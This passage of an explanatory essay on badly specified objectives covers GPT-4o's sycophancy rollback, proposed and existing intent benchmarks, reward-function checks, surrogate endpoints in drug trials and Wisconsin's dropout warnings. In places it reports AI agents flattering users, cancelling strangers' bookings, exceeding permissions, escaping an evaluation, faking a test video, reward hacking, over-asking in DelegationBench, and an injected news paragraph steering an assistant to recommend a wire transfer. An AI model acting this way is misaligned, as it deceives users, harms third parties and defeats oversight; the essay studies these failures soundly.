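The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

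OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, perhaps seconds after reading it. The users in the A/B test were also watching the system, and many apparently enjoyed the flattery without recognising it as a fault.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic to OpenAI, because odd models are common during development, it is hard to say exactly what is off about them, and relying on qualitative judgement feels risky.

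The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testers report that something feels off with 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that draws such a report then has a 25% chance of a serious fault. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real rates. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so even a 25% chance would have justified spending a few days finding out what the testers had noticed. Once somebody suspected flattery, a few dozen conversations in which the user was plainly wrong would probably have confirmed it.

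OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Most importantly, it committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even when the A/B tests look good. This commitment could help with faults that nobody has named yet, which a sycophancy test would miss, provided that somebody senior is willing to delay a launch because of a feeling that something is wrong.

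### The Genie coefficient

Ideally, finding a bad objective would not depend on the right person feeling uneasy. In July 2026 Schneier and Raghavan proposed a benchmark that would tempt AI agents into behaviour that a reasonable person would reject, and score their responses. They call the score the Genie coefficient. They have not published a benchmark or any results.

The score would cover two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who gave King Midas his golden touch, takes a request literally and produces something the user never intended. It might change the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. A "golem" genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague, does what the user wanted but causes harm in the process. It might pose as millions of buyers to get a concert ticket, crowding out everyone else. The agent that cancelled strangers' gym reservations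 was a golem. An agent that fetches the second quarter's figures instead of the third's has made an ordinary mistake that fits neither category.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies such failures and includes real examples. A student of Asian descent asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it gave her lighter skin and blue eyes, which fits the Dionysus description. Another user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. The purchase is harder to classify because the user may well have wanted eggs but hadn't asked Operator to buy them.

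Schneier and Raghavan propose a test in which human judges decide whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Each task would contain a temptation, such as an unauthorised shortcut, and some tasks would be impossible to do honestly. The agent would have real tools inside an isolated copy of a real system. A harness is the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and controls how freely it can act. Testers would also run the same model in different harnesses to see which limits stop it from misbehaving.

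An agent's score would depend on its worst behaviour, with each failure weighted by its harm. Testers would also have to measure how much useful work the agent does, since otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions. Scoring by the worst case prevents hundreds of harmless runs from hiding one disaster, but the score then depends on the number of runs. An agent that does something terrible in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of being caught in 10 runs and more than a 99% chance in 500. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if testers run them equally often.

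This design addresses the problem that bad behaviour may never come up in testing, but only for temptations that the benchmark's designers think of. The judges could still miss a well-disguised failure, as Wen's evaluators did. A commenter on Schneier and Raghavan's essay also doubted that testers could isolate such a realistic system, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from an evaluation that same month.

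Schneier and Raghavan hope the standard will also help to assign blame. A user would be responsible for the plain meaning of a request, and the system would be at fault if it departed from that meaning. Another commenter rejected this and compared the user to a builder who knowingly chooses weak steel. The comparison fits a company that deploys an unreliable agent better than it fits someone who only wanted to get into a gym class, but it does show that measuring how an agent departed from a request can't settle who should be held responsible for the result.

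### Whether anyone already measures intent

Schneier and Raghavan claim that no major benchmark measures whether an AI system does what its user means. The newsletter post *The Genie Problem* (EHO Musings, 2026) disputes this, arguing that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. Several benchmarks from earlier in 2026 support the objection.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 language models on 205 requests with unstated requirements. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. The agent could discover each requirement by exploring a simulated phone or computer. Two independent experts checked that the hidden requirement in every scenario was something users in general would expect. The best model met all the requirements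 in 48.3% of scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

Other benchmarks measure something close to golem behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether programming agents take unauthorised actions while doing harmless tasks. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), summarises the benchmark's results from about 7,500 runs. Agents in permissive harnesses overstepped substantially more often than agents in one that asks before continuing. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was allowed to do, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, so a test that always included that sentence would have missed this behaviour in Claude Code.

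*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across its combinations of agents and models. It also points out that the usual benchmarks count runs with unauthorised side effects as successes, because they check only whether the agent completed the task.

*EComAgentBench* (2026) tests shopping agents and separates the requirements that the user states in the request from those the agent has to learn from the user's profile or by asking. The model gpt-5.4 met 88.1% of the stated requirements but only about 70% of the others. Nearly every model had read the profile, so the difficulty was in using the information. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) takes its hidden requirements from real users of a map service and keeps only those that the users' later behaviour supports, so its criterion doesn't rest solely on experts' ideas of what a reasonable person wants.

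The claim that nobody measures intent is too strong, unless it depends entirely on the word "major". Schneier and Raghavan make a better argument when they mention some related research and complain that nothing ties it together. None of these benchmarks covers both kinds of failure across many domains with scores based on the worst and most harmful behaviour.

*The Genie Problem* makes the more basic criticism that agents have too much authority. Schneier and Raghavan had cited an experiment in which Willison asked Anthropic's model Fable to track down a stray scroll bar. It opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server, none of which he had asked for. EHO Musings asks why it had permission to do any of this, and recommends having the agent propose the smallest reasonable fix and wait for approval. On this view, a useful benchmark would measure whether an agent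 asks before it takes a consequential step that nobody has authorised. The criticism is a little unfair to Schneier and Raghavan, who also want to find out which limits a harness should impose, but testers can check whether an agent asks first without working out everything the user wanted.

In one study in *DelegationBench* (2026), models received a standing policy that either let them take a certain action or required them to ask first. They followed the policy in 99.7% of cases when it required asking but in only 73.5% when it let them act, which makes them look overcautious. But three of the twelve task templates involved sending messages and didn't include the text to send. In many of the requests that the checker counted as needless, the models were asking for this missing information. Without those three templates, they followed the policy in 97.3% of cases when it required asking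 and 95.3% when it let them act.

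## Checking the objective before the system pursues it

Vibe checks and benchmarks full of temptations examine a trained system. A developer can also examine the objective itself before training. She still needs some information from outside the objective, for the same reason the hospital did. But just comparing how the objective scores a parked car and a crashed one can reveal a serious mistake.

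### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks for reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Most of the checks take only careful reading and some arithmetic. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning. The researchers applied the checks to reward functions from 19 papers on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of these papers closely and wrote to most of those ten papers' authors for missing details.

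| Check | What the designer looks for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of for its results | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| Preference order | A higher total for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards favoured a crash over staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more danger than people would accept | All 9 rewards did this |
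| Loopholes | Bad habits in the trained system that raise its reward | No catastrophic ones found |
| Missing attributes | Results that matter but don't affect the reward | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same result | A crash penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the trained system does well | All 8 groups that described their process |
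| Incomplete description | A paper that leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

Shaping can backfire, as it did with the racing boat. In one of the papers, the reward penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated these hints from the reward for what the designers wanted.

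An invented reward shows how the checks on preference order and risk work. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres of progress and loses 50 for a crash. On a 20 km trip, a car that crashes halfway finishes with 100 − 50 = 50 points, while a parked car gets 0. The crash scores higher than staying parked, although hardly anyone would prefer it. On a 1 km trip, the same reward passes the check because a car that crashes halfway finishes with −45, below the parked car's 0.

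The risk check catches the fault on either trip. It asks for the probability $p$ of a safe trip at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{safe trip})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where $G$ is the total reward. For the 1 km trip, $0=10p-45(1-p)$, so $p$ is about 82%, or 4.5 safe trips for every crash. With the half kilometre before the crash, that makes one crash every 5 km. (The quicker way to see this is that 5 km of progress earns 50 points, which is what a crash costs.) A car that crashes every 6 km scores better than one that never leaves the garage.

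As a human benchmark, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. None of the nine rewards they could analyse required safer driving than that. Under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which real safety standards don't apply.

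Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small. A car that can't yet drive will crash often, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves. The true value may be very large. If the car earns 1 point per 100 metres, a designer who wants at least 100,000 km between crashes has to set the penalty at a million points. To avoid guessing such numbers, the researchers suggest expressing every outcome in money, as government agencies already do for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

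These checks work only if people agree about the comparison and somebody thinks to make it. In another example from the paper, a car earns reward in proportion to how much of the route it covers. One taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, and another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both earn the same reward on average, though the researchers would much rather use the service that cancels. Comparing crashed cars with parked ones would not reveal this fault.

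### Learning from a trained agent

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and change the reward. In a survey reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% of 24 expert practitioners said they had designed their latest reward this way. The designer can judge the agent's behaviour, but good or bad behaviour may come from either the reward or the learning.

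Booth and colleagues watched 30 people choose rewards for a learning agent. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth. Each had an hour to train an agent for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The aim was for the agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

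A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added hints of their own. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the final rewards still gave the right behaviour the highest score, but only 47% did when they were as far apart as possible.

Most of them had ranked the four conditions from worst to best and given each a suitable number, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. These numbers look sensible, but they can make never eating the best policy. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. If the agent walks to the food, eats for ten steps until it gets thirsty and walks back, it earns roughly 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 points in 28 steps.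 It can earn about 8.4 in the same time by standing at the water and drinking.

Trial and error also led participants to fit their rewards to one learner. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly generous definition of overfitting, because one better result was enough. A separate experiment without participants supports the same point. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, then ranked them again after changing only the discount factor, which sets how much less an agent values later rewards. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07. One reward produced an average score of about 12,600 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 with 0.8.

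Language models can now run this cycle themselves, writing the reward code and revising it after each round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such methods on simulated robots. To check the benchmark scores, two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots. Their ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly for robots that help patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26).

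One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. Force isn't visible in video, so neither a person watching nor a language model judging the same frames can detect it. On the walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained humanoids earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted a humanoid by hand to hop while facing backwards, and it earned a comparable reward. So the fault was in the benchmark's reward, and better training would not have removed it.

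### Measuring agreement with a person

Knox's preference check gives a yes or no for each pair of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned it into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did, and the designer calculates which member of each pair earns more reward. The coefficient is

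$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that only the person does. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1. Nobody has to know the true reward or train an agent on the proposed one.

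In the researchers' driving example, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash therefore has an expected reward of 4, so it scores higher than staying parked, although a sensible person would rather stay parked. The reward ranks the other five of the six possible pairs as the person would, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

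Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the food and water task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they had the coefficient. The 93% is close to a best case, because the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own performance measure. A real expert would have been less consistent, and the study didn't count the time needed to produce a ranking.

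*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with a more demanding task. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for a reward that trains a simulated craft to land on a pad between two flags. All eleven saw 15 pairs of video clips, a human expert's preference for each pair, and the score their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

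The difference was statistically significant ($p=0.042$), but the groups were very small. The average of 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which is about the largest possible for five success rates with that average, so one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four rewards almost never. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. They prove that, with error-free preferences and a model flexible enough to fit them, the best reward in the limit agrees with the person on every pair in the dataset.

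The guarantee covers only the clips in the dataset. If all the clips show cars on empty roads, a reward can score 1 and still give no weight to cyclists. Muslimani and colleagues therefore advise choosing clips that show very different behaviour. The coefficient also counts every disagreement equally. Two rewards can both score 0.67, one because it ranks a slightly slower safe trip too high and the other because it ranks a one-in-ten chance of a crash too high. A designer needs to look at the pair that lowered the score, as well as the score itself.

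### Comparing several plausible objectives

A developer who doubts one label can train a second program on a different label and compare the two programs' choices. The care-management study showed that you can't tell from scores which label is better. But in the six-patient example, the choices by cost and by need differ only on patients 1, 3, 4 and 5, and a doctor who reads those four records will soon find the very ill man with low bills.

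This saves a lot of reading in a larger hospital. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and 300 places, and two programs agree on 200 patients but each picks 100 whom the other rejects. A doctor can read all 200 disputed records in a few days, whereas a random sample of 200 would include only about four disputed records.

The comparison shows where the choice of label matters, but the doctor still has to decide who should get the place. It also misses any error that the labels share. If many of the patients on both lists have illnesses that the programme can't help with, the comparison won't flag them, so the doctor should also read some of the undisputed records. The comparison is more useful when the rival labels err for different reasons. A label based on the number of hospital visits, for example, would probably have many of the same faults as cost.

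### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A system could consider rival objectives without a designer naming them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that treats the reward it receives as evidence about the reward its designer intended. How much the robot can learn from that evidence depends on which situations the designer had in mind when she wrote the reward.

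In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests its reward on maps with only these kinds of terrain. When the robot is later put to use, it encounters lava. Her reward gives lava no meaningful value, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into it.

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the stated reward, $\tilde M$ the training world and $w$ one possible set of intended weights. The vector $\tilde\phi$ describes the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training, for example the average number of squares of each terrain the robot crosses. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training world by her true standards. By Bayes' rule,

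$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the robot sees Alice's reward, and $\beta$ is higher for a more skilled designer. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards she might have written, so that weights don't get extra probability just for making every behaviour look good.

No behaviour on the training maps crosses lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward Alice could have written, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde Z$. If the robot started with independent beliefs about the weights, it learns something about grass and dirt but stays exactly as unsure about lava as before. The proof about tests that can't detect a bad objective also relied on Alice's training maps looking the same whether or not she minds lava. Here, the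 robot can at least recognise that it is unsure about lava.

Being unsure what lava is worth isn't enough to keep a robot out of it. Suppose the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, the detour takes eight steps, and each step loses 1 point. The robot thinks the lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. A robot that maximises its average score takes the direct route, which averages −4, while the detour scores −8. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the direct route could score −14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine inference about the intended reward with this kind of cautious planning, and report that it did substantially better in their grid worlds than following the stated reward literally.

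The method can also expose a distinction the designer never had to make. In another grid world, two sensors always agree about the target during training, and Alice's reward happens to rely on one of them. In use, one sensor registers some squares as the target while the other registers them as grass. The cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors identify.

Gravel is also new to this robot, so its caution may make it take the long way round a perfectly good path. A worse limitation is that the method assumes the stated reward works well in training. If the hospital used this method, the program would treat the choice of bills as evidence that the hospital really wanted to spend money on expensive patients. The study by Booth and colleagues partly supports this assumption. Many more of their participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts than in the hard ones, so a reward is better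 evidence about some situations than others. But 17% of the rewards failed even in the easy layouts.

Two later papers from this line of work change what the designer does. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, so they never have to find one set of numbers that works everywhere. A program then combines these rewards into a probability distribution over the true reward. The program in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead looks for new environments that would help the designer correct a driving reward. It recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they seemed. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy but led the automated car to crash. The designer in that experiment was simulated and already had the true reward, so it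 could always give a useful correction, whereas a person shown the same road would have to work out which number to change.

### Asking the person

A robot that is unsure about lava could ask Alice. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue that developers should treat asking a clarifying question as an action the system can choose, along with answering, refusing, asking for confirmation or passing the matter to a person. If training rewards only completed tasks, a question counts as a delay. They present a framework and argue for it, but report no experiment.

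Suppose acting on the wrong reading of a user's request is 50 times as bad as annoying him with a question. Asking is then better whenever the chance of a wrong reading is above 2%. But the agent has to use its own estimate of that chance. If it thinks the chance is 1% when it is really 30%, it will go ahead without asking. The CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help had this problem, and asked only after they had gone wrong.

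The limited evidence from experiments with language models in 2026 is consistent with this account. The models in DelegationBench nearly always asked when a policy told them to, but somebody had already decided which actions needed a question. The shopping agents in EComAgentBench had to decide this for themselves, and they often missed what the user hadn't stated. Neither result measures how often an agent will notice on its own that an ordinary request has two reasonable readings.

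A question can also leave out the part of the plan that the user might object to. "Shall I go ahead and get you into the class?" invites a yes from the man at the gym because it doesn't mention that the class is full and that the agent would cancel someone else's booking. To ask about the cancellation, the agent has to recognize that he might object to it, and an agent that could recognize this would often not need to ask.

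### Systems that understand what people mean

One objection is that all this was needed only for machines that couldn't understand a sentence, like the Outcome Pump. On this view, the user of a language model could tell it to do what he means. If he were still nervous, he could ask how it would carry out the request and give permission only if he liked the plan. A more capable system would be better at working out his meaning, so specification errors should become rarer as systems improve, and the user would no longer need any skill.

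This argument is right about many of the cases in which a request leaves out something that nearly everyone wants. A model needs little or no special instruction to predict that most people would object to cancelling strangers' reservations. Reading the plan before the system carried it out would also have caught the cancellations. Understanding what people want still helps only if the system's objective uses that understanding, but suppose the system does its best to follow the user's intentions.

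The system may lack the information it needs to tell what a user wants. Suppose 70% of the people who write "clear my Friday" want their meetings moved to another day and 30% want them cancelled, and nothing in their messages or calendars shows which. A system that acts without asking will be wrong at least 30% of the time, however intelligent it is, because it receives the same input from both groups. It can do better only by asking or by getting more information about their lives, which they may not want to give it.

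The system also has to know whose intentions to follow. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, imagine an assistant that drafts emails for a financial firm and reads the news for background. An attacker plants a paragraph in a news story telling any AI assistant to recommend that the client wire money to an account. The assistant interprets the paragraph correctly and puts the recommendation in its draft, and a busy manager sends it. Kumar and Jha would add a rule, enforceable by a program, that material from the news feed may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations to act. They complain that people who write such rules for AI systems have no shared vocabulary or principles for doing it well. Their rule would stop this attack, but as with any written requirement, someone has to foresee the need for it.

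Understanding perfectly what a person means doesn't help him if he is mistaken about what he wants. It also doesn't settle whether the system should serve his instructions, his interests, or one of the levels Gabriel distinguishes between them. A system that keeps the man at the gym out of the class to protect his injured knee must rely on some standard other than what he meant, and he may not accept that standard.

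Approving a plan in advance protects him from the problems he can recognise in it. But he could easily approve a plan to "free up a place in the class" without realising that it involves a cancellation, and he may miss the cancellation if it is step 14 of a longer plan. He also relies on the system's own description of the plan. Luu's coding agent supplied a convincing video of a test that it had faked, so an agreeable description is weak evidence of what will happen.

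Finally, a developer who wants to rely on a system's understanding has to test it on example requests labeled with the right interpretation. She could have human judges supply the labels, as the proposed Genie coefficient would. Suppose her judges all assume that "clear my Friday" means cancelling the meetings. A system trained and tested on their answers will score perfectly, even though 70% of its users will lose meetings they wanted to keep.

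## Measuring the outcome instead of the proxy

The judges who took "clear my Friday" to mean cancelling the meetings would learn of their mistake when users looked for those meetings. What happens to people after a system acts can reveal a bad objective, if somebody records it and has something to compare it with. Medical researchers do this by measuring both a proxy and the outcome it stands for, in patients who receive a treatment and in similar patients who don't.

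### The arrhythmia trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs that suppress the extra beats might therefore save lives, but in the 1980s nobody knew whether they did. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine on 2,309 patients and checked recordings of their heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main part of the trial, where they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded, as measured by the proxy, in everyone who went on to take it. The table shows the outcomes over the next ten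 months, on average, for the patients on encainide or flecainide and their comparison group.

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or a cardiac arrest that the patient survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death was 1.6 to 4.5, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, so the organisers stopped giving patients these two drugs and continued the trial with moricizine. According to Journal Watch, the final analysis found that 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

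*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that pharmaceutical databases covering more than 3,000 patients who had taken these two drugs showed no sign of the danger before the trial. Some heart patients die whatever their doctors prescribe, so a doctor who loses one patient on a drug can't tell whether the drug or the disease killed them. The 22 deaths in the placebo group show roughly how many to expect without the drugs.

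### When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

In the same year, the statistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict rule for when researchers may use a proxy, or surrogate endpoint, in place of the true one. A valid test of whether the treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. He turned this into a condition that researchers can check against data:

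$$\lambda_T(t\mid S(t),x)=\lambda_T(t\mid S(t)).$$

Here $\lambda_T$ is the rate at which patients die (or reach some other outcome) at time $t$, $S(t)$ is the history of the surrogate up to then, and $x$ is the treatment. Once you know a patient's surrogate history, also knowing the treatment must not help you predict the patient's risk. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and its effects on risk must not happen to cancel out.

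When a surrogate has two values, such as few or many extra beats, a group's death rate is the average of the rates for patients with few and patients with many, weighted by the share of patients in each category. If the treatment doesn't change either of those two rates, it can change the group's death rate only by moving patients from one category to the other.

A correlation between proxy and outcome guarantees much less, as these invented figures show.

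| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with few extra beats | 50% | 90% |
| Death rate among patients with few extra beats | 2% | 7% |
| Death rate among patients with many extra beats | 6% | 11% |
| Death rate overall | 4% | 7.4% |

In both groups, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die, and the drug makes few extra beats much more common. The drug still nearly doubles the death rate, because it adds 5 percentage points to everybody's risk through some other effect. If the two groups are equally large, the correlation also holds in the pooled data, where the death rate is 5.2% for patients with few extra beats and 6.8% for those with many. Prentice's condition fails because patients with the same surrogate value have different death rates on the drug and on placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this pattern the surrogate paradox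 and gives the arrhythmia drugs as an example.

A proxy can also mislead for reasons other than a harmful side effect. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which discusses cancer trials, lists confounding and changes of treatment that doctors make in response to the surrogate. As an example of confounding, a badly damaged heart might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, so a drug could remove the beats and leave the damage. The paper quotes the statisticians Fleming and DeMets: "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Proposed surrogates often predict which patients will do well, but less often which treatments will work. To check whether a surrogate predicts how well treatments work, researchers can compare many trials and see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more.

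Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower it, but is unlikely to be valid for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. For a learned system, $x$ can stand for the program, so every newly trained program is a new treatment. Points in the boat-racing game may well have been a fair guide to how human players raced, but not to how an agent raced once it learned to circle in the lagoon. A developer who has validated a proxy on last year's system therefore can't assume it will work for this year's.

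*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One obvious difficulty is that checking them requires data on the true outcome, which people use surrogates to avoid collecting.

A disappointing result on the outcome also doesn't prove that the proxy was bad. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found that simulated cancer-screening trials had, on average, a 76% chance of detecting an effect on advanced cancer but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. Many trials will therefore find a significant effect on a valid surrogate but not on the outcome. The arrhythmia trial was easier to interpret because it found a large harm, which is much stronger evidence against a proxy than failing to find a benefit.

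### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

For learned systems, the treatment is often a decision that somebody makes based on a prediction. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which warned schools about pupils who might not finish high school on time. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including test scores, family income and school size, to label the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The state's education department recommended that schools attend first to the high-risk group, about 11% of pupils.

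The predictions were fairly accurate, with an AUROC of 0.80. Among the study's 215,000 or so eighth-graders, nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The scores understated pupils' chances of graduating, which would have done little harm if the error had been the same for everyone. But among pupils who actually had an 80% chance, the scores were around 0.35 for White pupils and 0.6 for non-White pupils. A school that worked its way up from the lowest score would have reached those White pupils first.

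The state wanted more pupils to graduate, and accuracy is an awkward proxy for that. If a high-risk label gets a girl extra tutoring and she graduates as a result, the label helped her, but the prediction counts as a mistake. Perdomo and colleagues write that high-risk predictions should be "self-negating prophecies". If schools got every pupil with a high-risk label to graduate, that group would have a higher graduation rate than the low-risk group, and the system would look useless by the measure its developers had trained it on.

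To estimate the effect of the labels, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which takes advantage of a sharp cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's predicted probability of graduating, and gave the high-risk label if the total, $u$, was below 0.785. Pupils at 0.784 and 0.786 are practically alike, but one gets the label and the other doesn't. If $Y$ is 1 for a pupil who graduates on time and 0 otherwise, the effect at the cut-off is

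$$\tau=\mathbb{E}\big[Y(\text{high})-Y(\text{moderate})\mid u=0.785\big].$$

Perdomo and colleagues took the pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that used the system, and fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side. They estimated $\tau$ as the gap between the two lines at 0.785.

The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Receiving a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). So the labels may have helped a good deal or not at all. The larger effect, if it is real, is substantial, at about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to count in that comparison, and a study would need about four times as many to have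 a good chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The design also provides little evidence about pupils far from the cut-off. A boy with a score of 0.3 might have gained more from the label than one with 0.75, or he might have been beyond the help his school could offer. The estimate also covers only the effect of the label, not of any particular kind of help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. If the labels had no effect, schools may have ignored them, or acted on them without having anything useful to offer.

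Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual predictions at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then compared the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk under each. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the simpler model's group. They argue that help raising each pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in either group, because both have plenty of room to improve.

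That depends on how the help works. If it instead worked for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time, it would raise the on-time graduation rate by 4.9 points in the full model's group and 4 points in the simpler model's group. The simpler model also overlooks struggling pupils in good districts. But even on this less favourable assumption, a seven-point difference in the share of such pupils each model picked leads to a difference of less than one point in graduation.

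### More code without many more downloads

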